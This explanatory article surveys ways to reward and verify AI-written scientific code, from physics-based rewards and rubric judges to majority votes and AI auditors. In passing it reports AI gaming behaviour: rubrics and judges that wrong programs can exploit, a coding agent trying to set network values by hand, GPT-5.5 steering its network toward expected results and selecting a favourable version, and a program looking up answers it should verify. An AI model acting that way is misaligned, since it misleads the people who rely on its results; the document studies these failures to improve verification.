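Application code and scientific code differ in kind, not just in degree, when someone finds a wrong program that the verifier accepted. If a date function accepts 29 February 1900, a developer can add that date to the test file, and the verifier will catch the mistake in every later training run. Such repairs can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired nine of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

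An engineer who suspects that the bracket simulation's result of 187 °C is wrong can't add the right temperature to a test file. Partial checks and comparisons with other programs can rule out some wrong programs, but training would still reward any wrong program that passed them all.

Human review is also a weaker safeguard for scientific code. METR's reviewers could find missing tests and poor style by reading the code, but even a line-by-line reading can miss numerical errors such as cancellation. For some modelling choices, such as whether to exclude the 17 °C coating result, even a perfect reviewer could not supply a correct answer, so a verifier that rewards only one option enforces a convention.

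## Which rewards have been tried where ordinary tests do not exist?

When answers are missing, researchers can train a model on problems that computers can already solve and hope that the skill carries over to the rest. Cai and colleagues at MIT did this in July 2026 using reinforcement learning with verifiable physics (RLVP), which trains a model to write PDE solvers and gives each solver a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

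### The teacher solvers

The team started with the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model. Only 17% of the 7B version's programs ran, and none passed. Nearly every group of eight programs would have scored zero or close to it, leaving the model very little reward to learn from during reinforcement learning.

The models therefore learned from examples first. Cai and colleagues collected 71 numerical methods for eight families of equations, including those for pollutant transport, underground water flow and the wave after a dam breaks. They then trained each model to reproduce 2,048 examples of solver code based on these methods.

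A faulty teacher would pass on its faults, so the team measured how quickly the teachers' errors shrank on finer grids, and checked some teachers against manufactured solutions and others against published results. The observed orders of accuracy were close to the theoretical ones, such as 0.99 for a first-order method and 1.97 for a second-order one. The manufactured solution for underground flow was a weak test. It combined $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$ with a map of the rock that stays the same when $x$ and $y$ are swapped, so a solver that read the map with its axes swapped would have passed.

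### A reward that measures accuracy

During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight solvers for a problem. The verifier runs them on hidden cases and multiplies three scores:

$$R = V \times R_{\text{traj}} \times R_{\text{phys}}$$

The first factor, $V$, is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The second depends on the relative error $L$, which is the size of the difference between the program's solution and a hidden reference solution, divided by the size of the reference:

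$$R_{\text{traj}} = e^{-L/0.05}$$

Cai and colleagues derive this formula from an ordinary pass-or-fail test. They imagine drawing the tolerance at random, rather than fixing it, from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, which makes strict tolerances more likely than lenient ones. The probability that a program with error $L$ passes is then $e^{-L/0.05}$.

The table applies this to the eight PDE solvers from the previous section, which all scored 1 when the verifier checked only whether they ran. It leaves out the third factor.

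| Error | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | +1.08 |
| 0.2% | 0.96 | +1.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.90 | +0.84 |
| 1% | 0.82 | +0.56 |
| 2% | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| 4% | 0.45 | −0.63 |
| 7% | 0.25 | −1.29 |
| 10% | 0.14 | −1.65 |

The signal also persists as the model improves, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Even a group with errors between 0.1% and 0.2% produces advantages of ordinary size.

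This is a problem when the reference itself is slightly wrong. In the heated-bar example, the standard scheme with 32 cells gives temperatures 0.08% too high. If those temperatures were the reference, a program that returned the exact temperatures would score 0.984, while a program that copied the scheme would score 1. Both would pass a pass-or-fail test with a 1% tolerance.

### Why a residual alone is a poor reward

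The third factor uses the residual, the amount left over when the verifier substitutes a computed solution into its equation. Calculating the residual doesn't require a reference solution, so it might seem ideal as a reward for unsolved problems.

Suppose a bar starts at 100 °C throughout and its ends are then kept at 0 °C. Its temperature $u$ obeys

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} - \alpha\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} = 0$$

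A program that returns $u = 0$ everywhere and at all times gets a perfect score without solving the problem, because both derivatives are zero and so is the residual. The same is true for every homogeneous equation, meaning one that $u = 0$ satisfies because it has no separate source term.

Scoring the initial condition as well would catch this program, because the bar started at 100 °C. But a program that returned 100 °C everywhere and at all times would still pass, because both derivatives are zero and the starting temperature is right. Only a score for the boundary conditions, here the temperatures at the two ends, would catch it.

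For this equation, the three scores together are enough in principle. If the residual is never larger than $r$, and the starting and end temperatures are wrong by at most $b$, then the error after time $t$ is at most

$$b + rt$$

Such a bound is much less useful for a chaotic system like the weather, where a tiny residual can grow into a large error.

The verifier also has to estimate the derivatives from values at grid points, so it can favour a less accurate program. For the steady bar with the manufactured solution $\sin(\pi x)$ and 32 cells, a verifier that estimates $u''$ from each point and its two neighbours finds a residual of about 0.08% of the heat source for the exact solution. It finds no residual for the standard scheme, which uses the same estimate, even though that scheme's temperatures are less accurate.

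RLVP therefore doesn't reward the smallest residual. It compares the overall size of the program's residual, $\rho(\hat u)$, with that of the reference solution, $\rho(u^*)$:

$$R_{\text{phys}} = e^{-L_{\text{phys}}/2}, \qquad L_{\text{phys}} = \frac{|\rho(\hat u) - \rho(u^*)|}{\rho(u^*)}$$

A program gets full marks here even if its residual is as large as the reference's, which allows for the reference's own discretisation error. The test is lenient, since a program that returns all zeros has an $L_{\text{phys}}$ of 1 and still gets an $R_{\text{phys}}$ of 0.61. That program fails on accuracy instead, because its relative error is also 1, which gives an accuracy score of $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths.

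The accuracy score needs the hidden reference, so RLVP can train only on problems whose answers someone can compute. Cai and colleagues mention a version of the residual score that needs no reference, but they didn't test it.

### Results on the eight training families

The team tested the models on 143 new cases from the same eight families. A program passed if its typical error was at most 1% of the range of the reference solution.

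| Model | Programs that ran | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 17% | 0.00 |
| 3B with RLVP | 69% | 0.63 |
| 7B with RLVP | 80% | 0.68 |
| 14B with RLVP | 92% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 0.23 |

The trained 7B model's programs ran about as often as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but passed almost three times as often. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and none of the models could run or debug its code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The 3B and 7B models never solved fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, while the 14B model had a pass@1 of 0.62.

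Part of the trained 7B model's advantage over Sonnet probably comes from following the reference's conventions. On underground flow, its best programs typically differed from the reference by about $4\times10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. But the reference is also approximate. Its discretisation had an error of about 0.0003 when the team tested it on a smooth problem with a 32×32 grid. To match the reference so closely, the model's programs must have used the same discretisation and reproduced its errors.

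Another family describes a chemical spreading through soil. According to the paper, the concentration has zero slope at the far end, so nothing diffuses out there. But the trained 7B model's best solver, which the paper prints, sets the concentration just beyond that end to a small multiple of the slope. This keeps the concentration there close to zero and lets the chemical drain out. The solver still matched the reference to about 0.03%, which suggests that the reference also lets the chemical drain out.

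All of Sonnet's programs for this equation ran, but none passed. Its best programs had a median error of 5.35%, the same as the best from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both models also had an error of 10.8% on underground flow. They had probably both solved the same version of each problem, while the reference solved a different one.

However, the training did more than teach conventions. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, three quarters of the trained 7B model's attempts passed, compared with a quarter of Sonnet's, so training had made good solvers much more common. Sonnet's best programs were still more accurate, with a typical error of 0.18%, compared with 0.30% for the trained model's best.

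### Transfer to ten new equations

RLVP can't train on problems without answers, so it helps with them only if what the model learns from other problems transfers. Cai and colleagues tested this on ten equations that were in neither the teacher bank nor the reinforcement learning.

| Pass@1 on new equations | Untrained | After the teacher examples | After RLVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
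| 7B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 14B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The averages rose at every size, but unevenly. The 14B model's gain from reinforcement learning equals its improvement on one equation, the Gray–Scott model of two reacting chemicals, where its pass@1 rose from 0.25 to 1.00. Its gains and losses on the other nine equations cancelled out. For example, the untrained 14B model solved two-dimensional transport with mixing 38% of the time, and the fully trained one never solved it.

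The 7B model improved on four equations. For one of them, which combines transport, mixing and a reaction, it adapted a method it had learned for Burgers' equation by adding the missing terms. This is good evidence that it can recombine what it has learned. But about nine in ten of its programs for new equations still failed, and the scores for individual equations are rough because it wrote only eight programs for each.

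The paper's results for the 7B model also show what each part of the reward contributed:

| Reward | Training families, pass@1 | New equations, pass@1 | New equations, solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| $V \times R_{\text{traj}}$ | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| $V \times R_{\text{traj}} \times R_{\text{phys}}$ | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Rewarding accuracy helped everywhere. The residual score made little difference to pass@1, though it may have helped the model find a working solver for more of the new equations. The paper presents the first two rows as a controlled comparison but not the third, so the apparent gain on new equations could be due to chance.

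### Training only on programs that run

A simpler approach is to have a strong model write many programs, discard those that fail to run, and train a smaller model on the rest. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) did this for FORM, a language particle physicists use to simplify very large algebraic expressions. FORM is so rare that leading open models wrote no working programs for a set of 100 tasks until they were given a guide to its syntax.

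DeepSeek V4 Flash generated about 10,000 candidate programs. A filter removed those that had vague instructions, didn't run or produced trivial output such as 0. A second model then checked whether each remaining program followed its instruction. Adding further examples and some questions and answers about the language brought the training set to 4,633 examples. Training Qwen3-8B on this set took about 35 minutes on one GPU.

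The trained model got 97.7% of 664 fully specified tasks exactly right, compared with 75.5% for GLM-5.2, a model almost 100 times its size that also had the syntax guide. On the 100 open-ended tasks, 83% of the trained model's programs ran, but it matched the reference on only 16 of the 89 tasks with checkable output. The best of the larger models matched the reference on five.

The figure of 16 is a lower bound, because some instructions were too vague to determine the answer. In one task, the reference multiplied the result by a symbol that was not in the instruction. Chargeishvili adds that the model's lead may partly reflect familiarity with such unstated conventions, since similar methods produced the training data and the references. But vague instructions can't explain the results on 44 tasks from a FORM tutorial, because those tasks were fully specified. On these, 19 of the model's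 programs ran and only six matched the reference.

In one failure, the instruction asked for a sum of powers of $x$. The program should have built $x + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5$ in a loop, but each pass replaced the total instead of adding to it, so it printed $x^5$. The first three stages of the filter would have accepted this program because it runs and its output is not trivial, so only the second model could have caught the error.

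This method does not use reinforcement learning, though Chargeishvili suggests it as a next step. FORM would suit reinforcement learning well because it can subtract one expression from another and check that the result is exactly zero, so no tolerance is needed. But someone would still have to supply the correct expression.

### Problems with planted answers

In statistics, a program can generate both the data and the answer. *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains agents on 8,642 simulated hypothesis-testing tasks. For each task, a language model writes code that generates a dataset, and it also writes a question about that dataset. The code then applies the standard statistical method to the data, and the result serves as the answer key.

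This avoids the problem with the simulated coating data, where a correct analysis of noisy measurements could miss the true effect. Some tasks also include missing or impossible values, so an agent that applies a method mechanically can lose the reward.

The weakness is that somebody has to decide which analysis is standard. *Fisher-R1* also reuses data-generating processes across several study descriptions, so a mistake in one process would recur in tasks about different subjects. The kernel experiments showed that training can turn mistakes into habits when they are repeated like this.

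Checking against planted or labelled answers can also reward a wrong formulation. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), a model turns a written problem into equations, a conventional solver finds the best solution, and the model earns the main reward if the result matches a labelled answer. Suppose the model omits the limit on storage space when planning a factory's production. If the best plan never fills the warehouse, the answer is still right and the model still earns the main reward. Varying the numbers so that storage sometimes runs out would expose the mistake.

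### Expert rubrics scored by a model

When no single number can measure the quality of a piece of work, a rubric can list what an expert would look for, and a language model can score each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The reward is the total weight of the desirable items the program satisfies and the undesirable items it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items.

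Suppose a rubric for the engine bracket simulation gives 4 points for refining the grid until the result settles, 3 for checking that heat is conserved, 1 for plotting the temperature and 2 for not typing in a result by hand. A program that uses the wrong alloy's conductivity can earn all 10 points, while a correct program that lacks only the plot gets 9.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) limits this problem by scoring the final answer separately from the rubric, but that requires a reference answer.

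*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent result for scientific code. Its agent, Faraday, has an hour to write and run code that recreates a figure from a published paper without seeing the original figure. Faraday is a 27B model that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5. The researchers trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and tested it on 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and materials research.

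Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task, covering the figure, the scientific claim, the experiment, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty. It worked without seeing the original figure so that the rubric would focus on the claim instead of details such as axis ranges. A separate GPT-5.5 judge saw the figure and could inspect and rerun the agent's code before scoring it.

According to this judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds barely narrowed the gap. The researchers also found changes that a pass-or-fail test of the figure would have missed. In one task, a small network had to learn a precise rhythm, and training failed at first. The coding agent under Faraday tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5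 working alone steered its network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a favourable version.

The strength of this evidence depends on the judge. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts at the same task and compared their rankings with the judge's. The correlation was 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, when guessing would give 50%. Two experts agreed on about 65% of pairs, and two runs of the judge on about 83%. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Still, the judge's scores matched each other much more closely than they matched expert opinion, and averaging three of them, as the team did during training, removes only random errors.

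Experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. But these were cases where the judge had already given Faraday a clear lead, so they don't show that experts would prefer it on average.

A model can also learn to exploit its judge's biases. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, notes that using a single general rubric for all tasks allows this, so it uses rubrics that are specific to each question and change during training. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole piece of work afterwards may be harder to exploit than a fixed test, but say that this is not yet known.

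### Majority vote among a model's own answers

In the last approach, the model writes many programs for a task, and the trainer runs them on the same inputs. The trainer treats the most common output as correct, so it needs neither reference answers nor a judge.

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, tried this with a 4B model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. After training on half the problems, the model's success rate on the other half rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, a gain no larger than the statistical uncertainty. When they trained on all the problems, its average success rate rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to between 44% and 47%. Training had made the model's usual answers more common without making harder problems solvable. Taking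 a vote among the untrained model's programs gave a higher success rate, 41.2%.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such votes are. The models also wrote their own test inputs. Programs that agreed with the majority on every input were still wrong 44% of the time for a 4B model and 52% of the time for an 8B model. But programs that agreed on half the inputs or fewer were wrong more than 91% of the time.

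Disagreement with the majority was therefore a better sign of error than agreement was of correctness. So Xu and colleagues ignored the half of each group that agreed most with the majority and trained the model to make the low-scoring programs in the other half less likely. They also limited how random the model's output could become. The 4B model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 26.0% to 36.7%, compared with 27.8% when they used the vote as an ordinary reward and 33.8% when they trained on the contest's public tests. On three other sets of contest problems, average pass@1 rose from 13.8% to 25.4%.

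According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is not settled when training without answers works. Both experiments with code used contest problems, and there appears to be no published test of majority-vote rewards on scientific code.

Such a test would first have to define a majority. The outputs of contest programs either match or don't, but simulations rarely agree to the last digit. With a tolerance of 1 °C, 187.2 °C agrees with both 186.4 °C and 188.0 °C, but those two disagree with each other.

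Numerical mistakes that most programs share would be harder to deal with. Suppose seven of eight programs evaluate $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ as written and return 0 at $x = 10^{-8}$, while the eighth uses an equivalent sine formula and returns the correct 0.5. A majority-vote reward would favour the seven wrong programs. If the score depended on that input alone, the more cautious method of Xu and colleagues would ignore four of the wrong programs. But the other three would still score above the group's average, so training would make them more likely and the correct program less likely.

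## Can another AI model do the checking?

When most of a model's programs share a mistake, a vote among them rewards that mistake. A developer can instead have a separate model check each program. This model can read the code and give an opinion, or it can run something, such as the program itself on a finer grid, and base its verdict on the numerical results.

A model that only reads the code would probably accept the formula $(1-\cos x)/x^2$, because it matches the textbook. Running it at $x = 10^{-8}$ exposes the cancellation error, but only to a checker that knows the limit as $x$ approaches 0.

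### What a model catches by reading

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra read programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for individual steps of SciCode problems. Terra saw the task and the code but no tests. In one reading, it flagged 61.7% of the programs that failed SciCode's tests and 19.8% of those that passed.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 programs, of which 100 are wrong. At those rates, the auditor would flag 62 wrong programs and 178 correct ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms. It would approve the other 760, including 38 wrong ones. If the lab used only the approved programs, the share that are wrong would fall from 10% to 5%. This is a useful improvement, but not enough for the lab to trust any individual program.

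Having the auditor read each program eight times raised the share of failing programs it flagged to 72.8%, but also raised the share of passing programs it flagged to 36.0%. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem instead of the step, the auditor flagged even more of the passing programs, 68.7%. It sometimes did so because a program for one step didn't solve the whole problem. These rates are uncertain because SciCode's tests reject some correct programs, so some of the failing programs the auditor didn't flag may have been correct.

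Dong then compared the auditor with an ordinary program that traces each number in a report back to its source. In 49 cases, the short report, the results file and the run log disagreed somewhere, and the tracing program caught all 49. In another 25, Dong had written the same wrong number into all three, so the tracing program found no mismatch and caught none. The auditor caught 23 of these 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of its findings rested on wrong calculations, one of which gave 1 where the report had 1000.

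Those programs were small enough to work through by hand. When Dong gave the auditor tables of 120 rows, it missed the duplicated rows in all 20 tables that contained them, though a few lines of code can find such duplicates. For ordinary software, OpenAI reports that a code reviewer finds more faults, and is right more often when it flags one, if it can search the whole project and run code.

### How the Judge Agent works

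Yang's Judge Agent, one of three agents, applies the kinds of numerical and physical checks described earlier. A planning agent turns a scientist's description into a structured specification of the region, equations, boundary and initial conditions, required outputs and tolerance. The Judge examines this specification before a third agent writes and runs the solver.

At this stage the Judge checks whether the units match, the boundary and initial conditions are consistent, and the problem has a single solution that changes only slightly when the data change slightly. It also checks that the numerical method is stable, that the planner has classified the problem correctly, and that the computation is practical to run. A stability check would stop the heated-bar program with $r=1$ before it ran. In a combustion problem, the Judge rejected a common time-stepping method because some reactions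 were far too fast for it. A failed check sends the plan back for redesign, up to three times, or ends in a refusal.

After the run, the Judge calculates residuals and checks whether the results obey conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits. For example, it checks whether a quantity that can't be negative has gone below zero.

One example comes from tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from X-ray views taken at different angles. The 128 views covered half a circle, but the program written without the Judge assumed a full circle, so it put nearly every view at the wrong angle. It still produced an image, but with doubled edges, streaks and 5,326 negative values. The program written with the Judge used the correct range. However, another comparison in the same paper marks tomography as solved without the Judge, so the example doesn't show how often the mistake occurs.

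For the main test, 12 outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved with their own tools. The full system solved 64 of the 72, or 89%, compared with 53% without the Judge. On the 24 hardest problems, it solved 79% with the Judge and 29% without it.

### How eight failures fit with a 1.5% error rate

Yang also reports that the system gave silently wrong answers in 1.5% of cases. This is lower than the failure rate of eight tasks out of 72 because most of those eight failures were not wrong answers.

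| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, no warning | 58 |
| Correct, but the Judge flagged a possible problem | 6 |
| Refused because the problem was ill-posed | 3 |
| Refused because the description was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

In seven of the eight failures, the scientist got no answer, so the 89% measures how often the system was useful. The published 1.5% measures how often it misled. That figure comes from two silent failures in 134 cases, a total that includes the 12 problems Yang used to develop the checks and 50 inputs designed to make the system fail. Without those additions, one of the 65 answers the system returned was wrong, which is also about 1.5%.

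With only 65 answers, the true rate of wrong answers could plausibly be as high as 8%. Refusals are also a drawback, because the scientists had already found solutions they accepted.

Yang traces both silent failures to points where a small change in conditions selects a different solution. For instance, a straight column under a growing load eventually buckles to one side or the other. A program can find the wrong solution and still satisfy the equations, and the Judge had no check for this. Yang proposes changing the conditions slightly and solving again to see whether the answer jumps, but hasn't tested the idea.

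Yang counts 56 silent failures without the Judge. The checks on the plan caught 48 of them, and the checks on the results caught six more. The 12 development problems add little evidence, because Yang used them to design the checks and perfect performance on them was expected. Three outside researchers reran the system, but only on those 12. Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system. An independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks before any of them ran, and the outside scientists judged the results, so the test was fairer than most developers' tests of their own products. Still, another group would need to repeat it. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra attempts that redesign allows.

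The harder limitation is that the error bounds hold only if the AI-written specification is correct. Given 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, the planner got the equations wrong four times. The paper reports in one place that the Judge caught all four errors and in another that it caught 75%. The Judge recognised errors by mismatched units or impossible parameters. It could miss an omission, such as leaving out the heat a bar loses along its sides, because the units would still match and every parameter would still be reasonable.

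### Does an agent need ready-made checks?

A developer could write the checks in advance and let the coding agent use them while it works. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is better than describing the same checks in words. They gave 15 SciCode programs that had failed to agents running a DeepSeek model. Every agent received a written description of the checks, including the test inputs and tolerances, and could write and run its own Python. Half of the agents also received a program that carried out the checks.

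Each group attempted every task twice. Agents with the ready-made checks repaired the program in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 for agents with only the text.

This difference shows very little. Two attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so it makes more sense to count tasks than attempts. The ready-made checks did better on three tasks, the text did better on one, and the other 11 were ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 62.5% of the time. On another 12 tasks, each group repaired the program in 13 of 24 attempts.

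The biggest difference came from a molecular simulation, which the agents with ready-made checks repaired twice and the other agents never repaired. But the broken program already passed all five of the supplied checks, so they can't have pointed the agents to the fault. The agents repaired it by investigating with their own Python code.

The experiment suggests that a precise description was usually enough for an agent that could run its own code. It doesn't compare running code with only reading it, because both groups could run code. Ready-made checks may still save effort. On 12 PDE tasks, where both groups repaired nearly everything, agents with the checks produced 31% less text.

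### Judging a simulation by its pictures

Shende and Camburn's system runs the program but relies on a model to judge the result. It writes an animated physics simulation, runs it and saves eight frames at equal intervals. A vision model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks the frames against criteria written by another agent, such as whether a wave moves smoothly from left to right, and marks each criterion as passed, failed or uncertain. If the overall score is too low, a smaller model decides whether the requirements or the code caused the problem, and the system tries again. An animation costs about $0.20.

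The approach needs no reference solution and no knowledge of how the program stores its data. It should catch errors that are obvious in a picture, such as the spikes in an unstable heat calculation or the doubled edges in the tomography image.

Shende and Camburn report that most of their test scenarios reached the target accuracy and that the system did substantially better than generating code in one attempt. But the accuracy score comes from the vision model's own verdicts, so a high score is weak evidence that the physics is correct.

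Many of the errors described earlier don't show up in a picture. The river program's plot, for example, looked right even though its peak was far too low. Eight frames can also miss motion between them. If the frames are one second apart, a pendulum that swings back and forth once a second looks the same in every frame as one that does so twice a second. The system also rescales real times and speeds for the animation, so it is better suited to demonstrating a phenomenon than to calculating a temperature that an engineer will use.

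### Checking whole studies

Two projects in other fields have tested AI checkers on complete studies, where the error may be in the data, the code or the conclusion. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed an AI checker because their project had used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers about the effects of government policies, too many to check by hand. Their benchmark, CRED, inserts errors from a standard list into such papers and measures recall, the share of those errors that a model finds.

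Recall rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026, about eighteen months later. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% recall figure doesn't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises, since a checker that flagged every sentence would have a recall of 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, separately with the older Codex 5.5. The 99% figure also comes from papers with a single planted error each, and recall fell when a paper contained several. The models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reviewer.

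The other project, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), let AI agents do the research and review one another's work. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers, and one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Most of the experiments used small language models, so other agents could rerun the code.

The journal's referees at first saw only the text. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The criticisms were useful suggestions for what to test, but about half of the major ones did not change the main conclusion.

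Access to the code helped even when nobody ran it. The journal's editor read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch with the paper's claims in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up instead. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' earlier finding that an AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives updated figures for that work, in which accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with the records of how the research was done.

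Agents reproduced every headline result they tested by recalculating it from saved output, but they were much worse at judging what the numbers meant. Of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, which is a basic statistical mistake. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes the researchers, who expect stronger models to reduce many of the coding errors but think sound conclusions will still depend on people.

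*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a smaller case in which a reviewing agent reran the code behind five AI-written drafts and reproduced all their numbers. The main problems were again in the interpretation. One draft credited an improvement to the information in a language model's representations of text, although scrambled representations had produced changes just as large. The reviewing agent noticed this, and the author agent withdrew the claim. So AI reviewers can catch errors of interpretation, but not just by rerunning the code.

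### Why planted errors may be easier to find

Developers plant errors because they need to know the right answer to score a checker. In practice, the errors that matter are the ones people or agents make by accident and don't notice, and these may be harder to find than planted ones.

Suppose authors make 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and correct 90 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones before showing anyone their work, leaving 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. A checker that finds 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones would score 62.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but would find only about 37% of the errors that remain.

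*Rules to Tools* directly compares planted faults with natural ones. Ning and colleagues planted one fault in each of seven tasks, each aimed at a particular check, and the checks caught all seven. The same checks flagged only one of the seven programs that had failed naturally. Dong's auditor caught 23 of 25 planted wrong numbers, but when given short general programs that had passed their visible tests and failed hidden ones, it caught 10.7% in one reading and 30.0% in eight. The programs and the task also differed, so planting probably explains only part of the gap in Dong's results.

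*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 91 natural errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of them. Those models came from roughly the same period as the ones that found 30% of CRED's planted errors, so 30% is a fairer comparison than 99%. Codex 5.6 Sol might do far better on these papers too, but we can't infer that from its CRED score.

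When a benchmark uses natural errors, researchers know only about the mistakes that somebody has already found, so if a checker discovers a new one, it counts as a false alarm. This can happen even with material that researchers prepare themselves. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be free of errors, and eight of those 12 contained a real defect that Dong had overlooked.

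### When the checker shares the author's misconception

Planted errors are deliberate, so they also leave out the mistakes a model may make when it writes a program based on a false assumption. These mistakes matter more as AI models check each other's work, because the checking model may make the same assumption.

Suppose a checker that found 90% of planted errors reviews 1,000 programs, 100 of which are wrong. If the natural errors are similar to the planted ones, ten wrong programs will get through. If half of the natural errors instead come from misconceptions the checker shares, it will miss all 50 of those and five of the other 50, so 55 wrong programs will get through.

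Maier notes that many of the 936 agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. Dong's system tries to avoid this by requiring an auditing model from a different company. When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited its own SciCode programs in eight readings, it flagged about 26% of the failing ones and 18% of the passing ones, hardly better than flagging at random. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 73% of the failing programs and 36% of the passing ones.

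Shared misconceptions are only one possible explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra may be a better auditor, and the settings for Haiku made its eight readings almost identical. The result also depended on which findings Dong counted. On ordinary code, a stronger Claude model caught fewer faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra when only findings serious enough to block a program counted, but more when every finding counted. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, as models from four companies did when they all gave the same wrong answer to the particle-accelerator question.

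Running code can expose some mistakes that both models share, such as treating a textbook formula as always safe to compute as written. It doesn't help when the expected answer is wrong. If both models overestimate the thermal conductivity of the engine bracket's alloy by a factor of two, the author will put the wrong value in the program and the checker will put it in the test. Hamdi and colleagues found the same pattern when agents tested their own work. Exposing such a mistake requires an expected value from outside both models, such as a measurement of the alloy.

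## What happened when scientists used coding agents on real software?

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report that Li and colleagues published in July 2026, describes eight projects that used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in genetics and other life sciences. OpenAI staff coordinated the report, and scientists from universities, research institutes and companies contributed. Each group had to decide what would count as a correct result. An expected value from outside the model is easiest to get when a working program already exists, as it did for most of these projects.

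| Project | What the agents did | What counted as correct | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants | Modernised how the package is built, tested and released | The existing tests still pass | Maintainers adopted the change |
| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing | Made many small speed improvements | Output identical to the byte | 31% less running time |
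| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | Sped up the slowest parts | DNA fragments in the same order as before | 25% less running time on simulated data, 15% on human data |
| MHCflurry, which predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect | Replaced the underlying machine-learning library | Predictions within a small tolerance on 315 cases | Released to users |
| rustar-aligner, which finds where pieces of RNA sequence belong in a genome | Rewrote over 20,000 lines in the language Rust | The same result as the original for each piece | 99.8% to 99.9% agreement |
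| RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA data | Combined 15 tools into one | Numerically equal output | 15 minutes instead of 15.5 hours |
| HelixForge, which inserts mutations into real DNA data | Redesigned an existing tool for GPUs | Mutations appear where and as often as requested | 60 times faster, with less than half the frequency error |
| bayesm, which fits statistical models of consumer choice | Rewrote it in Rust, then added two new methods | Averages within a quarter of a standard deviation | At least 2.31 times faster |

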